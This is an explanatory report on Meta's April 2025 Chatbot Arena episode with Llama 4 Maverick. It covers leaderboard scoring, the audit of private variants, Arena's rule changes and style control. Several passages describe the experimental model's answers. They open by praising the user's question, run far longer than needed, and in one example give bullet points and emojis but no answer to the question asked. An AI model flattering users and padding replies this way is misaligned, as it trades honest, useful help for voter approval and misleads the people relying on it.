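# Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena: the April 2025 leaderboard episode and what it says about tuning for human preference

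## What did Meta put on the leaderboard, and what did it release?

In April 2025 Meta announced a large language model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score that put it second on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. The score came from an experimental variant that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. The released model ranked 32nd when the site tested it a few days later.

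Meta put one model called Maverick on the leaderboard and released another. The experimental Maverick appeared as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. The released Maverick is Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct, and anyone can download its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

### How votes become a score

Academic researchers, most of them at UC Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena in April 2023. The site was later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. A visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labeled Model A and Model B. If the choice is unclear, the visitor can continue the conversation. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor then votes for A, B, a tie or both bad, and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Each comparison is called a battle.

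In *Chatbot Arena*, a paper about their own site, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they ask voters to compare answers rather than mark them out of ten because it is hard to get a large and varied crowd to apply one grading rubric. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. Nobody tells voters what "better" means, so they may be rewarding a correct answer, a friendly tone or a tidy layout, and the site doesn't record their reasons.

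Simple win rates would mislead, because a model that meets weak opponents wins more often. The site instead fits the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number, chosen so that the gap between two numbers predicts how often one competitor beats the other. If a model's Arena score is d points above its opponent's, its probability of winning a battle is

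1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Two models with equal scores each have a one-half probability of winning. With a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so the higher-scored model's probability of winning is 1/1.56, or about 64%. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that a gap of 400 points gives odds of roughly ten to one. In its own analysis of Arena votes, that paper counts a tie as half a win for each side and drops the "both are bad" votes.

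The site chooses the scores that make the votes it has collected most probable. It gives extra weight to pairs that it seldom matches, so that its choice of opponents does not bias the scores. Chiang and colleagues write the formula with e in place of 10. Multiplying their coefficients by 400/ln 10, about 174, and adding a constant gives the 400-point scale. The constant is arbitrary because the formula uses only differences between scores, so a score of 1417 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. People often call these scores Elo ratings, after the chess rating system that the site used at first.

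*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of the site, lists transitivity of strength among the method's assumptions. If voters prefer A to B and B to C, the method predicts that they will prefer A to C, even if no voter has compared A and C directly. Ranks are coarser than scores. Under the rule that Chiang and colleagues describe, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence interval lies wholly above its own, so models with overlapping intervals can share a rank.

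### Preference tuning

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large collection of it, and then train it further to be useful in conversation. Preference tuning is the part of this later training that teaches the model to produce answers that people, or a model of their judgments, prefer. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer they will pick. The chatbot then answers prompts while an algorithm adjusts it toward answers that the reward model rates highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot on the compared pairs themselves. Both methods, in their standard form, use the same Bradley-Terry formula as the Arena score.

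So an Arena vote is the same kind of judgment that developers already train models on. A company that tunes a model toward what Arena visitors like should expect the model to climb the leaderboard, whether or not it improves at anything else.

The released Maverick was tuned too. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the release, describes three stages of later training for it: light supervised fine-tuning (learning from example answers), a longer stage of reinforcement learning on harder prompts, and a light round of DPO to deal with what Meta calls corner cases of response quality. The stated aim was to balance intelligence and conversational ability. The announcement gives no recipe for the experimental Maverick. Both models probably went through some preference tuning, but they differ in how much they received and what it aimed for, and the announcement doesn't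 explain those differences.

### From the announcement to 32nd place

Meta released Maverick and a smaller model, Scout, on Saturday 5 April 2025. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word), which makes it cheap to run for its size. In the highlights at the top of its announcement, Meta claimed that Maverick had a best-in-class ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), that score ranked second, just under Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o.

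The announcement also included a chart of performance against price, with Llama at the top. In the chart's fine print, Meta acknowledged that the version on the Arena was "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge, which credits the news site TechCrunch with the discovery. *llama 4 smells bad*, a sardonic FastML blog post, points out that the chart left out Gemini 2.5.

A careful reader could learn from this disclosure that a chat version Meta called experimental had earned the score, but could easily miss that this version was not among the models released. In the same list of highlights, Meta invites people to download "the Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick models today", and the sentence about 1417 has Maverick as its subject. Meta uses that sentence to advertise value for money, but the score came from a model that developers could not download. Simon Willison, an independent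 researcher who documents new models closely, told The Verge that the second place had really impressed him and that he was "kicking myself for not reading the small print".

The Maverick on the Arena was a different model from the one on other services, and users noticed the difference before most of them had found the fine print. Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), a newsletter post by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, reports that many people found the two drastically different in behaviour, even when they used the system prompt (the standing instructions to a model) that Meta recommended. Lambert thought the Arena version had a juvenile character and the hosted version a reasonable tone.

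Two days after the release, the Arena's operators said in a statement (reproduced in Willison, 2025) that Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expect companies submitting models to, and that it should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They promised to update their policies and add the downloadable Maverick to the leaderboard. They also published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. The experimental model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoji.

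The released version of Maverick appeared on the leaderboard within the week. By 11 April, a user on X had joked about having to scroll down to 32nd place to find it, in a post reprinted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It ranked below GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had been on the market for some time. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) confirmed the rank in an update of 12 April.

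The released Maverick ranked thirty places below the experimental version, but the ranks don't show how many points separated them, and the point gap determines how often one model would be expected to beat the other. With a gap of 100 points, experimental Maverick would win about 64 battles out of 100, with ties split evenly. With a gap of 150, it would win about 70, leaving the released model about 30. Many models have similar scores, so a modest change in score can move a model many places. The Decoder noted that the differences were often marginal, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above the widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The released model's 32nd place shows that Arena voters liked it clearly less than the experimental version, but is weak evidence that it was worse at, say, programming.

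The experimental model still ranked high after the initial excitement. In one of the simulations in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), which use Arena data with models from as late as July 2025, it comes seventh in the Bradley-Terry ranking, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash. People tended to prefer its answers when they did not know which model had written them.

### Three accusations and the evidence for each

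Critics tended to run together three complaints: that Meta had submitted a specially tuned model, that it had disclosed this poorly, and that it had trained Llama 4 on the tests themselves. These need to be considered separately because the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Meta does not dispute that it submitted a tuned variant. Its spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and described the Arena entry as a chat-optimized version that "also performs well on LMArena". Gabriel added that Meta had now released its open model and looked forward to seeing how developers would customize it. The Verge judged that the submission did not explicitly break the Arena's rules. The site had long allowed such entries. FastML estimated that about half the models on the leaderboard carried a label such as "experimental" or "preview",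 and Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested on the site before the launch.

The complaint about disclosure is much stronger, and Meta's own page supports it. The words "experimental chat version" and the line under the chart are accurate but incomplete. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* acknowledges the "experimental" label but objects that the company explained nothing further. Willison described the practical problem for a developer choosing a model when he told The Verge, "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on." Meta could have prevented the confusion with one sentence saying that the model with the score was not available for download. The Arena's operators rebuked Meta for this omission, but their wording leaves unclear how much they themselves had known about the entry, whose name ended in "Experimental" on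 their own leaderboard.

Soon after the release, a rumour spread that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets, which would be a more serious matter. Most benchmarks are fixed lists of questions with known answers, so a model that has seen them in training can score well from memory. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president of generative AI, denied the rumour on X, writing "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He said the uneven quality people were seeing came from the services hosting the models, which had received them as soon as they were ready and would need several days to get their set-ups right.

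Some independent evidence supports that explanation. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison (2025) describes sending a long prompt through one hosting service and getting a phrase that repeated until the model ran out of tokens. The same prompt through another host produced a short answer that followed the instructions. Scoring methods also affected the results. The testing firm Artificial Analysis at first rejected multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". The Decoder reports that once the firm accepted them, Scout rose from 36 to 43 on its index and Maverick from 49 to 50.

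None of this proves Al-Dahle's denial. Good results on a public test don't rule out the charge, whoever runs the test, because memorized answers would help there too. On a less familiar test of long stories, from the site Fiction.live, Maverick did badly, scoring 28.1% at 120,000 tokens against 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that had memorized answers to the famous tests might score this way, but so might an honest model that handles long texts poorly. The charge remained a rumour, which Al-Dahle denied. The Arena episode isn't evidence either way, because the Arena has no answer key to memorize. Visitors write their own prompts, and experimental Maverick got its votes by giving answers that they liked. Hosting faults cannot be the main reason the two Mavericks behaved so differently, since Meta itself said that one of them was a custom variant.

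### LeCun's account

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, then Meta's outgoing chief AI scientist, discussed Llama 4 in an interview with the Financial Times. According to Slashdot's summary of the interview, *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

Headlines took this as a confession. LeCun was a senior insider, and he went further than Meta's spokespeople had by saying that the purpose of the practice was to get better numbers. But he did not lead the team. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that he had recently said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, released in February 2023. He was also leaving on poor terms, to start a company based on the belief that such models will not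 lead to superintelligence.

His words fit what was already public, that Meta used one version of Maverick for the Arena and another for the remaining tests. They could also mean that Meta picked among several variants for each benchmark, which would be a broader practice than anyone had documented. It is unclear from the published quotations which he meant. He doesn't claim in them that Meta trained on test data.

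LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "was really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", and sidelined the whole generative AI organization. Many people had left, and LeCun expected more to follow. In June 2025, two months after the release, Meta had hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, as part of a $14 billion deal, and Wang went on to run a new laboratory for its most advanced models. It is hard to tell from LeCun's account alone how much of that upheaval the benchmark affair caused. Zuckerberg had other reasons to be unhappy with Llama 4. The Verge, citing The Information, had reported in April that Meta repeatedly postponed the launch because the model fell short of the company's own expectations.

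## Did private testing inflate the score, and what rules did the Arena change?

Private testing probably added a few points to experimental Maverick's score through luck, and perhaps more by helping Meta find the variant that voters liked best. The released Maverick was a different model, so neither effect explains why it ranked thirty places lower. The Arena has since blocked the most direct ways to advertise one model's score while releasing another. Companies may still privately test as many variants as the site has room for, and the scores aren't published.

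### What the audit found

A private variant is an unreleased model entered in battles under an anonymous label, with its score shared with the company that made it but not with the public. To find out how many there were, Singh and colleagues first assembled records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. But the Arena removes private variants from the data it publishes, so from January to March 2025 they also ran a script that opened about 150 battles a day and asked the models who they were, collecting 5,864 battles in total. The script did not affect the rankings, because the Arena discards votes in battles where a model reveals its identity.

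On the main leaderboard, the auditors found 27 private models whose responses named Meta as their maker, compared with 10 for Google and 7 for Amazon. In about 500 more battles on a separate leaderboard for models that can read images, they found another 16 from Meta, bringing its total to 43. They found no private models from academic laboratories.

These counts rely on chatbots' answers about their own origins, which can be wrong. The evidence is solid for some code names, such as "kronus", which identified itself as Meta's in 73 replies. But seven of the 27, all named "unicorn-engine" with a number, did so in four replies or fewer. Another company's model built on Llama's public weights might also call itself Llama. The counts could also be too low, because a script that sees 150 battles a day will miss some models. The auditors write in one place that all 27 appeared in March alone, but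 their records show two of them in battles in February.

More importantly, the auditors never saw the variants' scores. They showed that Meta had the chance to pick the best of many variants, but not that it did so. Some of the 27 may have been versions of Scout, or of models that Meta never released. In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2025, Singh and colleagues no longer name Meta and refer instead to "one provider" that tested 27 variants before taking second place.

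Both sides of the dispute that followed have a stake in it. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they started the audit because they thought the Arena was showing Cohere's model too rarely. They disclose all this. In 2024, the research group LMSYS, which ran the Arena, said the Arena's only funding was unconditional gifts. The Arena is now a company that sells evaluations to the laboratories it ranks. Much of the disagreement, however, is about arithmetic that anyone can check.

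### The best of many noisy scores

An Arena score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so two identical models will usually get slightly different scores. Suppose chance is equally likely to move each score up or down by 10 points. If a company submits one model, the average error in its score is zero. If it submits two copies of the same model and keeps the better score, that score is 10 points too high in three cases out of four and 10 too low in the fourth, for an average error of +5.

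Singh and colleagues prove this for any number of tries. Let F(x) be the probability that a single score is at most x. The probability that N independent scores are all at most x is then F(x)^N, and the expected maximum exceeds the expected single score by

∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx.

Wherever F(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1, F(x)^N is smaller than F(x), so the integral is positive. With two or more tries and any noise, selection bias makes the best score too high on average.

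The proof doesn't establish how large the bias is, and most of Arena's reply addressed that question. The two sides nearly agree on how much luck alone can add to a score. Scores get less noisy as votes come in. By the formula in the audit's appendix, the standard error of a score after n votes between evenly matched models is about 347/√n, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the auditors calculate a gain of 17.7 points, while Arena's simulation gave about 11. Part of the difference comes from an approximation in the auditors' formula, which puts the best of 50 normally distributed draws 2.8 standard errors above the mean. The exact figure is 2.25, which gives a gain of 14 points.

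Meta had fewer than 50 known variants on the main leaderboard, though possibly with fewer votes each. At the time, Arena listed a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes since testing began, so votes from the private phase counted toward the public score. By the same reasoning, the best of 27 identical variants with 2,000 votes each would gain about 16 points on average. A model with a 16-point lead wins about 52 battles in 100.

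The audit became known for much larger numbers, which come from a simulation. The revised preprint of May 2025 gives two inconsistent figures. In the main text, testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, but in the appendix, testing 20 adds only about 50, although testing more variants should produce a larger gain. The 100-point figure looks like a leftover from the first version, since Arena criticized a claim of "100+ points" in its reply to that version. Neither the NeurIPS abstract nor the slides that Singh, Nan and colleagues prepared for the conference give a figure for the simulated gain.

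Both numbers depend on how much the variants truly differ. The simulation draws their true scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200, and Arena fairly objected that the auditors had chosen its variance arbitrarily. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 from 20 requires about 27. The auditors had no scores from Meta's variants, so they could not tell which standard deviation was more realistic.

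"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports two small tests on the live site with Cohere's models. In March 2025, the researchers submitted the same version of Aya-Vision-8B twice, without telling the Arena that the two were identical. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on different benchmarks, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

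Arena complained that the auditors had left out the error margins, which it had sent them. It gives the scores of the two identical copies as 1069, plus or minus 27, and 1054 (rather than 1052), with a margin of 18 points on one side and 22 on the other. The intervals overlap, so there is no evidence that the copies differ in quality, which nobody had supposed. The auditors wanted to show that chance alone can put one copy several places above another, and wide margins make this more likely.

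The margins weaken the test in a different way. If ±27 is a 95% interval, the score is based on only about 640 votes, and a score based on 3,000 votes would have less than half as much noise. One pair of scores also can't establish a typical gain. With similar margins, the intervals of the 32B pair would overlap too, since the lower bound of the higher score would be 1070 (1097 − 27) and the upper bound of the lower score would be 1081 (1059 + 22). Even so, a gap of 38 points would be about twice the standard error of the difference, so voters may really have liked one version more than the other.

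### Why luck cannot explain Maverick's fall

An "inflated" score can mean one that is too high by chance or a high score for a variant that voters really prefer. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the technical note behind Arena's reply, criticizes the auditors' simulation for confusing the two. According to the note, choosing among variants with different true scores is not a problem, because "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job".

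In the revised appendix, the auditors treat the two cases separately. For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, they estimate a gain of about 56 points. They call all of it bias, which seems wrong. On those assumptions, noise accounts for only 9% of the variance between the measured scores. The company would therefore have found a model that Arena visitors like more, and about nine-tenths of the gain would remain in a new round of voting.

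If the company then releases that model, the score describes something people can use, so Arena's defence is partly right. But that doesn't make the comparison between companies fair, because a company with 27 tries can get closer to voters' taste than an equally capable company with one. In another of the auditors' simulations, the weaker of two model families came out ahead because its maker could test several variants privately while its rival could submit only one.

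Private variants also give companies more data. Cohere collected 5.9% of the prompts with one variant on the site and 19.4% with three, and the auditors' training experiment suggests that companies can use such data to do better on similar prompts. The site also picks some models for battles more often than others, which adds to the imbalance in data. On their busiest days in the auditors' sample, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, while Reka, a small startup, never got above 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. Extra battles give a company more prompts to learn from, though they don't raise a score by themselves.

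Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed that the operators' first response did not address the hidden scores. He wanted every top score to have a footnote giving the number of variants the company had tested and how the others scored. Readers could then distinguish a company that had searched for one high-scoring variant from one whose models all scored well. This seems to me the most useful reform proposed, because it would help whether the variant scored high by luck or because it appealed to voters.

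Luck is too small to explain Maverick's fall. In Cohere's tests, 17 points spanned four models and 38 points spanned nine, so at a similar density a lucky 16 points would move a model only a handful of places. Luck could also explain why the same model did worse on a second test, but the 32nd place went to a different model. Choosing the voters' favourite among many variants may well help explain why the experimental Maverick did so well, but if Meta had released that variant, it would have kept most of its score.

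### The rules from 2024 to 2026

The auditors describe private testing of several variants as an "unstated policy" that favoured a few companies. Arena answers that it has published its rules on unreleased models since 1 March 2024, and that any provider may submit as many variants as the site can handle. Both have a point, because under the 2024 rules LMSYS let providers test unreleased models anonymously and gave them the results in private, but those rules did not mention testing several variants at once. Arena in effect conceded this gap in its reply by promising to "explicitly state" that all providers may do so.

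It is harder to settle whether all providers knew about private testing. The auditors infer from the absence of academic laboratories that only some did. Arena says large companies submit more models because they develop more. It also says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. The auditors say Cohere had never tested privately before and did so for their experiments.

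The table compares the 2024 rules with three later versions: LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* (mid-2025), and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) and *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* (on the site in October 2026).

| Rule | March 2024, revised May 2024 | Mid-2025 | 30 April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models on the public leaderboard | Publicly available | Publicly available | Publicly available, or early release on the Arena | The same, but only first-party models available worldwide |
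| Several private variants | No mention | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Results of private tests | To the company only | To the company only | To the company only | To the company only |
| Written confirmation that tested and released models are identical | No | No | For early releases | For early releases |
| Preliminary scores after private testing | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum period of access | Two weeks | Two weeks | 30 days | 30 days |
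| Data for the public | 20% of votes, with prompts and answers | All votes behind the leaderboard, from 1 July 2025 | "A fraction" | "A fraction" |

The Arena's operators linked Maverick to a change of rules in their April 2025 statement, which Willison reproduces, but did not describe a particular rule. *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings* also reports an apology and updated submission policies. Yet the mid-2025 rules did not require the tested and released models to match. Two of their new provisions instead carry out promises that the Arena had made in its reply to the audit. One expressly permits testing several variants, and the other provides for a public list of retired models from 15 June 2025.

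LMArena's promise to share all the votes behind the leaderboard helped outsiders, who could now recompute the scores. The company also released 140,000 recent conversations in *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. By April 2026, Arena had reduced its commitment to "a fraction of the data", but it still maintained that anyone could audit the leaderboard from public data.

Between mid-2025 and April 2026, Arena added rules on early releases, which are the ones closest to the Maverick case. A company can now have a model listed before its general release if visitors can already chat with it on the Arena. The company must publicly commit to releasing the model within two weeks of the score and confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again under the rules. It also removes a model if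 the company withdraws access within 30 days.

If these clauses had been in force in April 2025, Meta could not truthfully have given the confirmation for experimental Maverick. The rules do not mention the episode, so it is unclear whether Arena wrote them with Meta in mind.

Only early releases need the written confirmation. A model that qualifies through open weights, a public API or a public service does not, presumably because outsiders can try it. A company could still put a chat-tuned version in its own app, list that version as a public service, and publish different weights under a similar name. Both models would be public, and a hurried reader could confuse them as easily as in 2025.

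Labeling scores as preliminary addresses the effect of luck in private testing. In its reply to the audit, Arena had promised a "provisional" label until a model received 2,000 new votes after release, but only if more than 10 models had been privately tested in parallel. The 2026 rules cover every model that a company tests anonymously and then releases, though they replace the 2,000 votes with "enough fresh votes". New votes are the right remedy for luck because the company chose its model before anyone cast them. If Arena pools 2,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, an expected gain of 16 points from luck falls to 8. The label doesn't remove the advantage of having more variants to choose from.

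By October 2026 Arena had also dropped a sentence that let providers choose a system prompt when it tested their public models. A company can use a system prompt to make a model chattier or change its formatting without further training.

### Did the Arena always list only public models?

In its reply to the audit, Arena claimed that it had "always" had a policy of publishing results only for publicly available models. This matches its written rules as far back as 2024, but not its practice in the best-known case, experimental Maverick. The claim would hold for that case only if Meta had offered the same variant in some public service, and Arena does not argue in its reply that Meta did.

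The Arena's operators put a model on their public leaderboard that their own 2024 rule should have kept off. This is consistent with The Verge's judgment that Meta broke no explicit rule, because the 2024 rule restricted what LMSYS could list, not how companies described their entries.

### What companies may still do

Under the current rules, neither the company nor Arena can stop the test of a public model once it begins, and Arena publishes the score. A company can withdraw a private variant at any time, and Arena reports the result only to that company. The site's capacity is the only limit on the number of variants.

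Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit on how many variants each provider could test at once, suggesting three, and for permanent publication of every score, including those of private variants. Arena adopted neither. It does record new models and changes of method in its public *Leaderboard Changelog*, and it keeps a separate list of retired models. But readers of the leaderboard still can't tell how many variants a company tested before the one listed.

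## How much of the experimental model's score came from style?

Part of the experimental Maverick's score came from style, but there is no reliable figure for how much. When the Arena adjusted for length and formatting, the model fell from second place to fifth, still far above the released Maverick's 32nd. The adjustment is rough because it can count good content as style and miss kinds of style that nobody measured.

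### What voters saw

The Arena's operators had published battles before the experimental Maverick's, for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model whose high rank had also puzzled people. LMArena's account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists a page of GPT-4o-mini battles from July 2024.

A reader commenting on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, complained that almost all of Maverick's answers opened with praise for the question. Replies to simple questions often ran past 1,000 words, with numbered lists, bold text, emojis and jokes, and the answer itself might not come until 500 words in. The reader guessed that the length also hid mistakes, because a voter would spot a wrong sum in the first line but might miss it in a long reply.

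Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data to AI developers, criticised the leaderboard and showed Maverick's reply to someone who asked what time it was. The reply had bullet points, bold text and emojis but no answer. A chatbot without a clock can't know the time, but it could say so in one sentence. Surge AI doesn't show a competing reply or a vote, so the example illustrates the model's style but not how voters judged it.

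Critics naturally pick the worst examples, but Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared the two models more systematically in *Feedback Forensics*. They had the released Maverick answer the prompts from the published battles, then asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether its answer or the experimental model's showed more of each of 40 traits. Their measure, strength, amounts to the share of pairs in which the experimental model showed more of a trait, minus the share in which the released model did, so it runs from −1 to 1.

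They also applied the measure to 10,000 English Arena conversations from June to August 2024 to see whether voters tended to pick the answer with more of the trait.

| Trait | Experimental compared with released Maverick | Answers that Arena voters preferred, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| More bold and italics | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 | 0.07 |
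| More concise | −0.75 | −0.09 |

The experimental model almost always wrote the answer that was wordier, more enthusiastic (0.95), friendlier (0.92) and more complimentary about the user's question (0.92). Emoji use, which critics often mention, was not among its ten most distinctive traits.

Voters preferred longer answers, but much less consistently than the experimental model produced them. A strength of 0.16 would mean that the longer answer won 58% of the time, if every battle had one longer answer and no battle was tied. The model also didn't match voters' preferences in everything. Voters mildly favoured answers that kept to a requested format, which the experimental model did somewhat worse than the released version. It also used many personal pronouns, though pronoun use had almost no effect on the 2024 votes.

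### How style control works

The Arena already had a tool for this problem, a second version of its score called style control, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced in August 2024 in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They ask readers to imagine one model that is accurate but terse, and another that is weaker on substance but writes long, attractively formatted answers. An ordinary Arena score mixes style and substance.

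The ordinary score comes from a logistic regression, a statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each battle has one input per model: +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right, and 0 for all the others. The regression gives every model a strength, β. If p is the probability that the left-hand model wins,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β_left − β_right.

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, written with natural logarithms. Style control adds a term for each style feature:

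ln(p / (1 − p)) = β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

The four z's describe how the two answers differ in length, headers, bold text and lists. The γ's are the style coefficients, which the regression estimates from the same votes as the β's. If long answers win more often than the models' strengths would predict, the length coefficient rises, and models that write long answers get lower strength estimates than they would without it.

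For length, Li and colleagues start with the difference between the two answers' token counts, divided by their sum, so the same gap counts for more between short answers. A 20-token gap gives 20/1020, or about 0.02, for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 20/60, or about 0.33, for answers of 40 and 20.

They then normalize the features so that the coefficients are comparable. The usual way is to measure each feature in standard deviations, its typical spread across battles. The Arena's length coefficient in April 2025 was 0.2381. In an otherwise even contest, a lead of one normalized unit in length therefore raises a model's chance of winning from 50% to 1/(1 + e^(−0.2381)), or about 56%, which is worth about 41 points of Arena score.

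The 900-token answer's advantage depends on the size of a unit. For example, if the standard deviation of the ratio were 0.25, a ratio of 0.5 would be two units above the value for answers of equal length. The longer answer would then win about 62% of the time against an equally strong model, as if its own model were rated 83 points higher.

Because every model has its own β, the regression estimates the effect of length mostly from variation within models, by comparing battles in which a model's answer was longer than its rival's with battles in which the same model's answer was not. It then applies that estimate to every model, including experimental Maverick, which hardly ever wrote the shorter answer.

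In the first results, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On the Arena's harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. Length had by far the largest effect, and Li and colleagues describe the effects of formatting as second order.

### From second place to fifth

On 7 April 2025, The Decoder switched on style control and found experimental Maverick in fifth place, with 1307 points. Meta had advertised the model's higher place in the default ranking, which did not use style control.

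We can estimate the effect of style by comparing Maverick's lead over the same rivals with and without style control. The 110-point difference between the advertised 1417 and the style-controlled 1307 doesn't measure this effect, because the zero point of each ranking is arbitrary and style control recalculates every model's score, not just Maverick's. Arena has since released the full history of its leaderboards, with and without style control, which makes this comparison much easier.

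Style could have had a large effect on the score even though the model fell only three places, because a model keeps its rank if its rivals lose points for the same habits. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked just above experimental Maverick in the ordinary ranking, had some of those habits. On 500 Arena prompts, Findeis and colleagues found that it was much wordier than GPT-4o (0.74), used more bold and italics (0.71) and was more likely to compliment the user (0.55).

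### Emojis and tone

Later in April, Arena researchers Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emojis and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* They counted the emojis in each answer and had Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. They told it to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the topic.

With these features added, experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 both fell below their places in the ordinary ranking, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose style is plainer, rose noticeably. The table gives each feature's coefficient and its approximate value in Arena points per unit. The last column comes from a second regression that left out length and formatting.

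| Feature | Coefficient | Arena points per unit | Coefficient with emojis and tone only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | 41 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | 5 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | 3 | – |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | 2 | – |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −1 | −0.0048 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 5 | 0.0419 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 3 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −4 | −0.0463 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −7 | −0.0516 |
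| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | −1 | 0.0008 |

Once the regression accounts for tone, an extra emoji makes roughly no difference. The emoji coefficient is slightly negative, but too small to show that emojis put voters off. This result contradicts a popular explanation of Maverick's success. Surge AI lists emojis among the easiest ways to climb the leaderboard, and the software engineer Sean Goedecke writes that chatty, friendly answers with emojis get more votes. Such answers may well win more often, but the regression provides no evidence that the emojis are the reason.

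Tone seems to matter more, although the raw win rates exaggerate its effect. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, a gap of about 98 points. In the full regression, the coefficients for very positive and neutral tone are only 0.054 apart, or about 9 points. The units are not quite the same, but even three times that effect would leave most of the 98-point gap unexplained. A likely reason is that cheerful answers come more often from strong models. Chen and colleagues observe that recent models sound more emotional than their predecessors, and recent models also tend to be better.

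People don't always prefer cheerful answers, either. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the very negative answers were often replies to people who had asked the chatbot to "roast" them.

### When style control became the default

In early April 2025, visitors to the leaderboard had to switch style control on. By 26 August it was the default. Arena announced in its changelog that day that the search leaderboard would instead default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry score for now, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. The changelog begins on 14 July 2025 and lists no general switch to style control, so the change probably came between early April and mid-July.

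The text leaderboard therefore no longer ranks models by the kind of score that Meta advertised. A model that wins by writing at length now gets less credit for it on the page most people see, though the uncorrected score is still available.

Arena has used the same technique for other biases. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had turned into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

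### Too much correction or too little

Style control doesn't settle the question, because length and formatting may be related to the quality of an answer. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning problem, where writing out the steps adds length and may also lead to a better answer. The regression attributes to length some of the wins that are due to the reasoning, so a model that writes thorough answers scores lower than it should.

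The answer depends partly on what counts as style. Goedecke argues that longer answers seem better because they contain more facts, and he treats the added length as a stylistic choice, though someone who wanted those facts would call it substance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a confounder, a factor that distorts the comparison, is partly open to interpretation.

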